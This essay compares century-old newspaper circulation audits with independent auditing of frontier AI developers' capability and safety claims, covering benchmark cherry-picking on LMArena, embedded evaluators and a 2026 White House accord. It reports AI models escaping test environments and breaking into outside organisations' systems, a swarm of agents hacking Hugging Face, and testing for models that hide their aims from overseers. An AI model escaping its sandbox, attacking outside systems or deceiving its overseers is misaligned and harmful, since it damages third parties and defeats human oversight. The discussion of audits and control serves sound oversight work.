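# Lessons from circulation auditing for independent AI evaluators

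## Why advertisers set up circulation audits, and what AI evaluators do today

Circulation auditing is an independent check of how many copies newspapers and magazines tell advertisers they distribute. It took its modern form in North America in 1914, when advertisers, advertising agencies and publishers founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations (ABC, renamed the Alliance for Audited Media in 2012), which examined publishers' records and issued its own figures. Other countries copied it, and later bodies did similar work for broadcast ratings and online advertisements. The ABC's audits sometimes failed, and several large American newspapers inflated their audited figures until the frauds came out in 2004.

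A related kind of checking has begun in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish their models' test scores and statements about how much danger the models pose. Outside organisations, here called AI evaluators, test the models or examine the evidence behind the statements. Their methods, funding and powers are still unsettled. The people who built circulation audits had to settle the same things, and AI evaluators can learn from the successes and mistakes of a century of auditing.

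### The advertiser's problem

Newspaper publishers sell copies to readers and space to advertisers. The price of the space depends largely on circulation, the average number of copies distributed per issue. By the late nineteenth century, a maker of soap or breakfast cereal might buy space in hundreds of papers, many of them in towns where the firm had no staff. The publishers knew how many copies they printed and how many came back unsold, but the advertiser had only the circulation figure on each paper's rate card.

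Outsiders found that number almost impossible to check, because copies left the plant before dawn for thousands of doorsteps and newsstands. Sales of the soap were a poor guide, because they also depended on the advertisement's wording, the price and the season. Some advertisers put a different reply address in each paper and counted the letters that arrived, but a small number of letters could mean either a small circulation or a dull advertisement.

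An invented example shows how this hurt honest publishers. Two papers each distribute 20,000 copies. The honest one states 20,000 and charges $40 for an advertisement, or $2.00 per thousand copies. Its rival states 40,000 and charges $60, which appears to be $1.50 per thousand but is really $3.00, so advertisers choose the worse deal. The honest paper still loses if advertisers learn that publishers tend to double their figures and so halve every figure they see. They then estimate the rival's circulation correctly but credit the honest paper with only 10,000 copies. The honest paper now appears to cost $4.00 per thousand against the rival's $3.00, so its publisher must either start lying or lose the business. Economists call this adverse selection, in which buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones end up driving out the good ones.

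The advertising trade knew well that newspapers padded their circulation figures. In January 1900 The Billboard, then a paper for the bill-posting business, told its readers that poster advertisers had no worries about circulation because with posters "padding is impossible". The Billboard had an interest in promoting posters, but its claim would have made little sense if advertisers had trusted newspaper figures.

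### Remedies before 1914

George Rowell, a New York advertising agent, first published his *American Newspaper Directory* in 1869. It covered more than 5,000 papers. Mike Lavery, then president of the ABC's successor, describes it in *Accountability for the World of Media, from 1914 to 2014 and Beyond* (2014) as the first attempt to publish a list of circulation claims. Rowell asked each publisher for a signed, detailed statement of copies printed. Publishers who supplied one got a rating in plain numbers, and the rest got a letter representing Rowell's own estimate. In later editions, he starred some ratings to show that he guaranteed the figure and would pay $100 to the first person who proved it false.

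The guarantee was clever because it gave strangers a reason to look for lies, but anyone who suspected a lie had to prove it. The evidence was in the publisher's press room and ledgers, so probably only current or former employees would have it, and $100 was little compared with what a large paper could earn by inflating its circulation figure. The letter ratings were guesses. Rowell also dealt in advertising space in the papers he rated and sold them advertisements in the directory, so a publisher could always blame a low rating on not having bought an advertisement.

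Next the advertisers tried to check circulation themselves. In December 1899 a group of manufacturers met in New York to set up the Association of American Advertisers, whose articles of association appear in The Billboard's *Association of American Advertisers Meet* (1900). Singer, Postum Cereal and Parke Davis sent representatives, and Eastman Kodak, Procter & Gamble and Johnson & Johnson asked to join. One of the association's aims was to "develop a means of ascertaining accurately" the circulation of publications that took advertising. It later sent examiners to papers that would open their books, and a paper that passed could print its certificate.

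This was a real audit and a great advance on a directory, but its weaknesses are visible in the founding articles. Only general advertisers, the makers of nationally sold goods, could join the association, so the publishers whose books it wanted to examine had no part in setting the rules. Local department stores, which bought a great deal of newspaper space, were also excluded. Dues were $100 a year. About two dozen firms attended the meeting and about sixteen more hoped to join, so dues would have brought in roughly $4,000 a year, at a time when the United States had more than 2,000 daily newspapers. That money also had to fund many other aims, from postal rates to trademark protection. Advertisers who didn't join could still read the certificates in the paper for free. The association was short of money for much of its life and never covered more than part of the press. Certificates also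 went out of date quickly, because a publisher could pass one examination and inflate its figures the following year.

Congress instead passed the Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912, which required publishers who used the cheap second-class postal rate to file a sworn statement with the Post Office twice a year. The statement had to name their owners and principal creditors. Daily newspapers also had to give their average paid circulation, the copies that readers had bought, for the previous six months. A publisher who failed to file could lose the use of the mail. Publishers challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1913.

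For the first time, every daily in the country had to report its circulation, on a common schedule and at some legal risk. Weeklies and magazines were exempt. The larger gap was that Congress required publishers to swear to their figures but did not provide for anyone to check them. The Post Office collected the figures without comparing them with press-room records, so a publisher willing to inflate circulation on a rate card could report the same false number on the form. The law's wording also allowed honest disagreement, since publishers could differ on what made a copy "paid".

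By 1913, advertisers had a public list, an examination of the books and a compulsory, regular statement, each from a different organisation. They lacked a body that combined the regular statement with the examination under rules that publishers would accept.

### The founding of the ABC

Advertisers again made the first move. According to Lavery, the Association of National Advertising Managers organised a Bureau of Verified Circulations in New York, while the Association of American Advertisers separately organised an Advertising Audit Association farther west. If both had operated under their own rules, publishers could have chosen their auditor, and advertisers could not have compared the resulting figures. The groups agreed to combine and held their first convention in Chicago on 20 May 1914. *About AAM*, from the ABC's successor, the Alliance for Audited Media, credits only the Association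 of National Advertising Managers, but the merger is more instructive. The new body also admitted publishers and advertising agencies as members and gave them seats on its board.

The organisation grew quickly. In a centenary article, Lavery, its own president, counts 600 founding members and 1,000 a year later, when the publishers among them had a combined circulation of more than 64 million. By 1954 there were 3,600 members and a combined circulation above 300 million. These figures show that publishers were willing to pay an outsider to check their books, but not what share of the press was audited in the early years, because the membership counts include advertisers and agencies as well as publishers.

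The example of the two papers with 20,000 copies each shows why publishers joined. An honest publisher who joined could show a figure that advertisers had no reason to halve, which was immediately worth money. Once the most honest papers in a city had audited figures, advertisers had grounds to trust the rest less, so the next most honest publisher had an incentive to join. Each new member made the remaining outsiders look more suspect. No law was needed to make publishers join, provided that advertisers and agencies favored audited papers.

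The British case suggests that publishers have less reason to join an audit when few of their rivals have joined. British advertisers, through their trade body ISBA, formed a separate Audit Bureau of Circulations (ABC UK) in 1931. According to ABC UK's *Our History*, the Daily Express group joined first, and 159 more magazines and newspapers followed over the next ten years. The same account puts the total above 2,000 publications in 1971, with an estimated 90% of press advertising spending, so a voluntary audit can come to cover nearly a whole market, though in Britain this took forty years.

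### Statement, audit, report

Under the ABC's basic routine, the publisher filed a certified publisher's statement every six months, on a standard form giving the circulation figure and its breakdown. The ABC released the statement to members as the publisher's own claim, still subject to audit. Later, normally once a year, an ABC auditor went to the publisher's offices and examined the records behind the statements. The ABC then issued an audit report with the auditor's own figure for the same period and any difference from the publisher's.

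Suppose a publisher claims a circulation of 52,000, and the auditor finds that the publisher failed to subtract 2,500 returns, which are copies sent to newsdealers and never sold. The audit report lists a circulation of 49,500 and shows the deduction, which is just under 5% of the claim. An advertiser who bought space based on the claim now knows how far off it was, as does every other member who reads the report.

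Advertisers buy space every week and cannot wait a year for an audited figure, so they need the statement. They can believe it because its author knows that an auditor will check it. Someone who lied under the oath of 1912 could also be punished, but only if somebody happened to find out. The drawback of relying on the statement is that people act on unchecked figures for some months. This is tolerable for newspapers because circulation changes slowly and the harm from an error is that an advertiser overpays.

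### What AI developers claim, and who relies on it

Frontier developers make two main kinds of claim. A capability claim is a statement of what a model can or cannot do, usually in the form of a test score. A safety claim is a statement that some risk is low or that some safeguard works. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a redacted risk report in August 2026. Companies choosing a model to build on rely on both kinds of claim, as do investors. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Governments rely on the claims when they decide how much to regulate. Anyone whose computers a badly controlled model might attack also relies on them, without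 choosing to.

That last group is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The most serious case so far was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, known by the name of one target, the AI company Hugging Face. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside the company knew things that would have changed outsiders' view of its safety, and outsiders learned of them only after the damage.

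AI developers are comparable to newspaper publishers because both sellers have private information about a figure that other people act on. The publisher knew the press run, and the developer knows how it trained and tested a model, which results it left out and what went wrong. A developer that reports an embarrassing result can lose customers to one that keeps quiet, just as the honest publisher lost advertisers. The comparison fits test scores better than safety. Outsiders can rerun many tests once a model is on sale, which advertisers could not do with a press run. A publisher always knew the true circulation, whereas a developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that a model is safe, so an auditor who only compares the claim with the company's records could confirm an error. Many of the people a dangerous model might harm are also not the developer's customers, so they cannot make the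 threat that led publishers to join the ABC, which was to take their business elsewhere.

### The evaluators

The best-known AI evaluator is METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could escape their developers' control. It investigated the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in testing for deception, such as a model hiding its aims from the people overseeing it. The British government runs the AI Security Institute, and the US Commerce Department runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by voluntary agreement with developers. Some commercial firms also evaluate AI systems for clients, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

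Much of these organisations' work is testing rather than auditing. An evaluator that runs a model through a set of tasks and publishes the score produces its own figure, much as Rowell did with his letter ratings. It acts as an auditor when it checks a developer's specific claim against a standard. The distinction matters because, as Curi notes, parts of the present system began as marketing for new models, with scores on coding and mathematics. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told her that many evaluations leave out how often a model writes insecure software and how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt.

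Nobody has settled who should audit AI developers. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established safety groups too close to the leading companies. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, though critics point to personal ties between its staff and theirs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a developer, proposed that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. Like rival publishers auditing each other, they would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also reason to exaggerate them. Curi reports that some doubt such reviews could happen at all between such fierce competitors.

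### The pledges of September 2026

Two promises made in the same month expanded the role of outside checks on AI. The first came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI was improving faster than developers could make it safe, partly because AI was now helping to build its successors, and that the industry should slow down. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

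Under that step, a developer gives a team from an outside organisation continuing access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators are to verify that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether the models and the training process behind them are aligned, meaning the models pursue the aims their developers intend. Amodei's precedent was bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervisors have legal authority, though, while Anthropic's evaluators had only the company's invitation at that point. The plan goes well beyond the ABC's routine in one respect, because an embedded evaluator could watch the work as it happened, before anyone had decided which records to keep. The ABC's auditor came after the period ended and looked at records the publisher had kept.

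The leaders of OpenAI and xAI responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial pressure makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. This objection is stronger against a plan that companies run by themselves than against embedded evaluators, since a company with something to sell is the kind whose statements need checking.

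The second promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers of control. First, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment. Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems reported. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

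The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety; Amodei, who had signed, told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu records. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The newspaper history supports him. A publisher who could choose what the examiner looked at would have had little to fear from the examination, and the ABC's figures were useful because the same rules applied to every member. It also matters who took part. The buyers organised the 1914 scheme and brought the sellers in, whereas every signatory in 2026 except the president came from a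 company that develops AI or supplies the chips for it.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then called for legislation based on five principles, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer.

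## Defining the figure to be audited

An auditor can count every copy correctly and still publish a misleading figure if the definition of a countable copy is loose. From 2001, American newspaper publishers had several lawful ways to report higher circulation without finding new readers. The definition of an AI test score gives developers similar ways to report a higher score.

### What counted as a paid copy

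Advertisers care whether readers pay, because somebody who buys a newspaper probably opens it, while a free copy may be thrown away unread. For most of its history the ABC counted a copy as paid only if it sold for at least half of the basic price, the publisher's regular advertised price. *BPA Amends 50% of Basic Rule* (Khait, 2000) says the audit organisations took this test from the American postal code of the 1880s. For an ordinary sale, the buyer also had to be the person who received the paper. *Hyping the Numbers* (Morton, 2004) describes how ABC auditors checked this by interviewing a random sample of subscribers.

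Some publishers wanted more freedom to run promotions with discounted copies, according to MediaPost's *Changes OK'd in Circulation Reports* (2000). The ABC's board agreed, and from 1 April 2001 a newspaper could count any copy sold for at least 25% of the basic price. In return, publishers had to report separately how many copies they sold for between 25% and 50% of that price.

Suppose a paper with a basic price of 50 cents sells 90,000 copies a day at full price and another 10,000 at 15 cents. Under the old rule, a copy had to bring in at least 25 cents to count as paid, so the paper's paid circulation was 90,000. Under the new rule, the minimum was 12.5 cents, so its paid circulation was 100,000. The figure rose by 11% although the paper had no new readers. An advertiser could find the 10,000 cheap copies in the full report and subtract them, but one who looked only at the total would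 have seen growth.

Publishers did use the rule. In the six months to March 2004, deeply discounted copies made up 15.5% of the paid circulation of Newsday, a large Long Island daily, the highest share among the country's top 20 papers. Slate took that number from Newsday's own reporting and accused the ABC of propping up a declining industry by defining paid circulation down. The ABC's chairman, Robert Troutbeck, called such writing irresponsible. Slate's charge leaves out the separate reporting of cheap copies, which protected careful buyers. But the ABC had kept the word "paid" and changed its meaning, so comparing 2000 with 2002 could mislead anyone who had missed the announcement.

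Some copies, called other-paid, counted as paid although someone other than an ordinary reader had bought them. They included copies for hotel guests, schools and the paper's own employees, and copies that a sponsor bought for other people to read. Newsday's employee copies alone came to about 5,500 a day. WARC, a marketing information service, reported that under the ABC's 2001 rules a hotel copy counted as paid only if it met the 25% test and the guest had either asked for it or seen it itemised on the bill. Otherwise it counted as bulk circulation, a less valued category.

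By 2004, growth in other-paid copies masked a decline in full-price sales. Jennifer Saba, in a 2005 article in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, cites a Prudential Equity Research study of 50 leading newspapers, whose total daily circulation fell by only 0.7% between September 2003 and September 2004. Over the same year, full-price home delivery fell by 2.5% and full-price single-copy sales by 6.8%, while other-paid copies grew by 34%. The total was accurate under the rules, but it now counted a different mix of readers.

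### Leaving out the weak days

Circulation is an average, so a publisher can also raise it by dropping low days from the calculation. There is an honest reason to do this, since an advertiser buying space for next month wants to know the circulation on a normal day, not on a day when a blizzard stopped the delivery trucks. Under the ABC's rules in 2004, a publisher could leave out up to 40 holidays and neighbouring days a year if sales fell at least 5% below those of the same day the previous week. Slate reported that there was no limit on days left out for bad weather, production failures and similar troubles. Newsday left out 31 days in the year to September 2003.

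Take an invented paper that publishes six days a week, or 313 days a year. On 282 days it distributes 500,000 copies, and on the other 31 it distributes 440,000. The true average is

(282 × 500,000 + 31 × 440,000) ÷ 313 ≈ 494,000.

If the publisher omits the 31 weak days, the reported average is 500,000. This overstates circulation by about 1.2%, which costs an advertiser little but can reverse the reported trend. If the paper averaged 497,000 the year before with no omissions, its circulation has fallen by 3,000, but it reports a rise of 3,000. The error always raises the average, since no publisher has a reason to omit the day after an election, when sales are unusually high.

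Papers varied widely in how many days they omitted under the rule, which made their figures harder to compare. According to the Prudential study, the top 50 papers omitted an average of two days a year. The New York Times omitted 20, the New York Post 29 and the New York Daily News 30.

### The tightening of 2004 and 2005

In July 2004, after Newsday and other papers had admitted to fraud, the ABC's board capped omissions at ten days a year. MediaPost's *Circ Audit Bureau Censures Big Papers, Adopts Stricter Policies* reports that the board also began a review of sponsored copies. Under the cap, the invented paper could still omit ten of its 31 weak days and report about 495,800, which is 1,800 too high instead of 6,000.

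In March 2005 the board went further, Saba reported. From April, newspapers with a circulation above 25,000 had to report an average for each day of the week as well as a combined figure for Monday to Friday. Smaller papers had to do so only if one day differed from the others by at least 15%. A board member from General Motors' advertising business told Saba that a film studio, or a shop holding a 13-hour sale, needs to know how many copies go out on a particular day, and a weekly average can be far off. Papers also had to list copies that third parties had sponsored through barter deals on a separate line and explain the arrangement.

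Publishers and advertisers still disagreed about whether sponsored copies should count. Dean Singleton, head of the MediaNews newspaper group, had at first opposed them because big papers could find sponsors more easily than suburban ones. He changed his mind after using them, and told Saba that a copy delivered to a home adds to readership no matter who pays for it. Stephen Johnson of Freedom Communications, another publisher, complained that the new disclosure made a legitimate way of selling papers look bad. Advertisers who supplied printed inserts complained about the expense, because they had to print and pay for an insert for every sponsored copy, and some papers did not let them opt out.

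Singleton had a point about readership, but advertisers knew what a reader was worth to them. According to Editor & Publisher, Newsday's new publisher, Timothy Knight, cut the paper's sponsored copies after meeting advertisers and learning that they did not value many of these programmes. The Los Angeles Times also cut back. Its daily circulation fell by 6.5% in the year to March 2005, and Los Angeles Times (2005) calculated that it would have fallen by 5.2% without the reduction in bulk sales. Reporting sponsored copies on a separate line settled the matter better than a ruling for or against counting them could have, because each advertiser could decide what a sponsored copy was worth.

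This worked less well for buyers who did not read the full report. Scott Stawski, a newspaper consultant, told Saba that national advertisers and agencies could interpret an ABC report but a local car dealer usually could not. Buyers like the dealer depend on the headline total, so the rule for what it includes still matters.

### How low the price can go

The minimum price for a paid copy kept falling. Under the Alliance for Audited Media's *2025 Bylaws and Rules* (2025), a newspaper copy counts as paid if the buyer pays at least one cent. Two other conditions now matter more than the price. Buying the newspaper must be the main purpose of the transaction, and the buyer must pay the cent on top of the value of anything bundled with it. If a subscription comes with cinema tickets worth $6.00, the reader must pay $6.01. Copies whose recipients do not pay generally go into a separate category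 called qualified circulation. The limit of ten omitted days remains, and the report must give the circulation for each of them. Figures by day of the week, which the 2005 rule made mandatory, are optional again, and publishers choose which weekday average to report.

A scandal in Europe shows that a one-cent test, without strong conditions around it, cannot distinguish a real sale from one the publisher funds itself. In 2011 the Guardian accused the Wall Street Journal Europe of channelling money to companies that then bought its copies in bulk. *Wall Street Journal resignation linked to 'circulation scam'* reports that sponsored copies at five cents or less made up 41% of the paper's daily sales. Dow Jones, the paper's owner, said the payments were for genuine services. ABC UK, whose rules for international titles required one euro cent per copy, investigated the contract with one buyer,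 a consulting firm. *ABC clears WSJ Europe over circulation agreement* reports that ABC UK applied its rules and found "no clear evidence" of a breach, although it called the payments "complex and at times circuitous". It then announced a review of its own standards.

Frequent revision also makes figures harder to compare over time. Poynter's *Why the newspaper industry is leaving six-month circulation reports behind* describes an industry-wide total as highly imprecise when compared with earlier years, because the rules kept changing and some readers were counted twice, for instance if they had both print and digital subscriptions. An auditor that changes a definition should publish the figure under both the old and new rules for at least one period. Had the ABC done this in 2001, the paper with 10,000 cheap copies would have reported 90,000 and 100,000 side by side.

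### What a capability claim has to fix

The statement "Model X scores 62% on this test" is about as informative as a circulation figure from 1900, and the reader needs to know at least five more things to interpret it.

- Which version of the model took the test, and whether customers can use that same version. Developers revise models under one name and can tune a special version for a particular test. Standing instructions that the developer places before each question also belong here, because they can change the answers.
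- Which tools it had. A model that can search the web or run programs may answer questions that it would fail from memory.
- How many attempts it had at each question. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and the tester counts the problem as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.
- How much effort or computing power it used. Many models have settings that control how long they reason before answering. Entries from October 2026 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* give the setting with the name, such as "Claude Haiku 5.5 (High)".
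- Who chose the published result, and from how many.

A usable claim might be that the version of Model X on general sale since 3 March answered 62% of the test's 500 questions, with one attempt at each, no web access and the high effort setting, and that the developer tested no other version. An auditor could check every part of that. There is no single correct choice of settings, just as there was no correct discount for a newspaper. Allowing five attempts may be fair when the user is a programmer who can test each answer and discard the failures, but unfair when the user is a patient asking about a drug. As with sponsored copies, it is sensible to report the cases on separate lines. The online advertising industry faced a similar decision about when to count an advertisement as seen.

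### The LMArena dispute

In 2025, people began arguing publicly about who selects the result. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. Developers advertise their leaderboard positions much as publishers advertised circulation.

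In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, including one called Maverick. The version of Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena's leaderboard was not the version it released, so buyers saw a score for a product they could not get. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that the entry reached second place. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that the entry was customised to suit human preferences and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). The Decoder added that scores on the leaderboard were often close together, so the fall in rank exaggerates the gap in quality.

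Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said of the Llama 4 results that they "were fudged a little bit". In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he says the team used different models for different tests. His account is second-hand, since he had little to do with the project, and he had an interest in the matter, since he was leaving after a rift with Meta to start a company built on a rival approach to AI. If he is right, each score could have been genuine for the model that produced it, but a reader who assumed that one model had produced them all would have been mistaken.

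Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) widened the complaint. Using data on 2 million votes and 243 models, the team found that developers could test several unnamed variants of a model in private and then publish only the one they liked. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before Llama 4 came out, and Google had 10 between January and March. The team found none from academic laboratories. Several team members disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

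To measure the benefit of testing several variants, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The team also ran a simulation, but its results are hard to use because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for testing 20 in another, and more variants cannot produce a smaller gain.

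LMArena rejected most of this. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. It estimated that picking the best score from 50 tests, with 3,000 votes each, adds about 11 points. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that picking the best variant is a proper use of a test if the variants really differ in quality, and that only the part of a high score that comes from luck is an error.

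### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,200. Each is judged by a limited number of voters, so its measured score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that about two-thirds of measured scores fall between 1,190 and 1,210. The average of all 27 is close to 1,200, but the highest score is likely to be around 1,220, because the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean. A developer that publishes only the highest score therefore overstates the model by about 20 points, even if every vote is genuine.

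| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, standard error 10 | Standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

The last row matches Arena's estimate of 11 points for 50 variants, if its standard error was about 5. The experiment with identical copies had wider margins, roughly 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10, and a 17-point gap between two identical models could easily arise by chance. Arena was therefore right that the experiment revealed no difference between the copies, and Singh and colleagues were also right that a developer free to publish the higher score would gain from it. Luck of this size can move a model a few places in a crowded part of the table, but it cannot explain the drop from second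 to 32nd, which came from testing a different model.

Measuring again also reduces or removes the excess due to luck. If the winning variant returns to the leaderboard, its expected score on the new votes is 1,200. Pooling the old votes with an equal number of new ones would leave an excess of about 10 points, and using only the new votes would leave none.

Arena has since adopted part of this remedy. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before release carries a score marked "preliminary" until it has collected enough fresh votes. A developer that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This deals directly with the Llama 4 problem. Arena has also narrowed another gap by removing a permission in the April 2026 version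 of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that let developers choose the standing instructions for a public model under test.

Developers may still test several variants, learn the results privately and withdraw the ones they dislike. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena adopted neither proposal. The newspaper auditors' treatment of omitted days is a better model. They now limit the number of omitted days and print the circulation for each one, so readers can include those days again. If a leaderboard printed "best of 27" beside a score and made the other 26 scores available, readers could make the same correction.

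### Defining a safety claim

A developer's claim that a risk is "low" is much less specific than a published test score. To make the claim auditable, the developer would first have to name the harm, such as a model helping an amateur to make a biological weapon, and say how severe it must be to count. It would also have to specify the model version and its safeguards, and say whether the claim covers the company's own staff and internal systems as well as customers. The developer would need to describe the attacker's skill and available time, since a skilled team with six months is a different test from a curious student with an afternoon. The claim would have to expire after a set period, because developers often change models and safeguards. "Low" also needs a number or a comparison, and the developer should state in advance what evidence would show the claim to be false.

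Parts of such a claim can be stated as counts. A developer might report that a filter blocked 980 of 1,000 harmful requests from an agreed set, or that a monitoring system caught 47 of 50 planted attempts at sabotage. An auditor can check these figures much as it would check returns from newsdealers. The rules about versions, attempts and selection also apply, but with the direction reversed. A safeguard looks stronger when an attacker gets fewer attempts, while extra attempts by the model make a capability score look better.

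It is harder to get from those counts to "the risk is low." A circulation figure is a count of copies that already exist, while a risk is the chance of something that may never have happened. If a model behaves safely in all of 3,000 independent tests, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million uses by customers would produce about 10,000 failures. The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when attackers look for situations that the testers did not think of.

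For the most serious harms, there is no series of trials to count, and waiting reveals little about the risk, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. That difference matters enormously to everyone exposed to the risk. Two competent evaluators could examine the same records, agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is low, because they weigh the untested possibilities differently, and more precise wording would not remove that disagreement.

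When a publisher leaves free copies of a newspaper in airports or waiting rooms, the Alliance for Audited Media's rules allow the report to include the number of copies left there, but no inference about what happened to them. An AI auditor could similarly certify the counts and publish any conclusion about risk separately, as a signed opinion with reasons. Otherwise, readers who see only that risk is described as "low" would mistake a judgement for a measurement.

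## Deciding who governs the auditor

The ABC's board of directors decided what counted as a paid copy, how many low-circulation days a publisher could leave out, and what happened to a publisher that lied. After several newspapers admitted fraud in 2004, critics asked whether the board worked for the advertisers who relied on the figures or for the publishers who supplied them.

### The board of 36

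In 2005 the ABC's board had 36 members. According to Saba, ten or eleven worked for advertisers, eight or nine for advertising agencies and about eight for newspapers. The rest came from magazines and from business and farm publications. The buyers of advertising space therefore held 18 to 20 seats, half the board or slightly more. The chairman, Robert Troutbeck, was an agency executive. Linda Thomas Brooks, a board member who bought advertising for General Motors, described an "eternal debate" between media companies that wanted higher profits and advertisers that wanted lower costs.

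The balance has hardly changed since, although the organisation merged with another auditor, BPA Worldwide, in 2023. Under the 2025 bylaws of the Alliance for Audited Media, advertisers and agencies elect 18 of the 35 voting directors and publishers elect the other 17, including six from news media. Every director must work for a member company, and the auditor pays none of them a salary. Members can nominate candidates only for their own division's seats, so publishers cannot nominate a friendly advertiser. No seats are reserved for readers or the general public, though the board may add up to three non-voting advisers.

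The board can change most rules by a simple majority of the directors present, so the buyers' majority of one depends on attendance. If two buyers miss a meeting that every publisher attends, the publishers have 17 votes to 16. Attendance matters especially when the subject is dull, such as the treatment of hotel copies.

### Was the ABC captive to publishers?

In August 2004 Jack Shafer wrote in Slate that the ABC was "captive of the very industry it monitors". He pointed to rules that let publishers raise their figures legally, and to audits that did not seem to have caught any of the recent frauds. Shafer also saw a difficulty with this charge, because Target, Pfizer, Sears and other large advertisers had a big delegation on the board. They had still let the board loosen the definition of paid circulation in 2001, against their own interests, and after the frauds came out they made no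 public demand for an investigation of the ABC's audits.

The board's defence was that a few papers had misbehaved. Scott Harding, a former chairman, told Saba that the small number of incidents showed the system was working. That is a poor argument, because an audit that misses most frauds will also turn up few incidents. In November 2004 the ABC defended its audits in a full-page New York Times advertisement signed by eight of the board's agency directors. These directors were buyers vouching for an auditor that had just failed them, which fits Shafer's account better than the board's.

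The tightening of the rules in 2004 and 2005 is stronger evidence in the board's favor. The board voted unanimously for separate daily figures, so the newspaper directors supported the change even though analysts at Prudential expected the tighter rules to reveal bigger falls in circulation. If publishers had controlled the board, they would have had little reason to agree, unless they feared that advertisers would otherwise stop believing the figures.

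Publishers influenced the earlier loosening of the rules without needing to outvote the advertisers. They brought both the problems and the proposed solutions, because a small change in a definition could decide whether a circulation director had a good year. An unnamed industry executive told Saba that the board relaxed the rules after a task force took up the newspapers' complaints, and that nobody expected the abuse that followed. Publishers were also in regular contact with the ABC's staff. Jeff Barber, the circulation director of a paper in Syracuse, said he shared everything with them, and another publisher said the ABC would happily approve a promotion in advance.

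"Captive" therefore overstates the case, but Shafer was right that holding half the board seats had not protected the buyers. Later events point the same way. After the scandal faded, figures by day of the week became optional again and the minimum price of a paid copy fell to one cent, even though buyers held at least half the seats, and at most a narrow majority. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but the buyers on the board seem to have pushed hard mainly when a scandal had their attention.

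### Why large buyers put up with bad figures

Shafer guessed that the advertisers' representatives were embarrassed, since they would have to explain to their bosses how publishers had profited without their noticing. There is also a financial reason. Suppose a newspaper distributes 100,000 copies, claims 110,000 and sets its advertising rates to match. About 9% of what each advertiser spends there is wasted. A car dealer who spends an entire annual newspaper budget of $20,000 in that paper loses about $1,800, or 9% of the budget. A national chain that spends the same $20,000 there, out of a $2 million budget spread across a hundred papers, also loses about $1,800, which is less than 0.1% of its budget.

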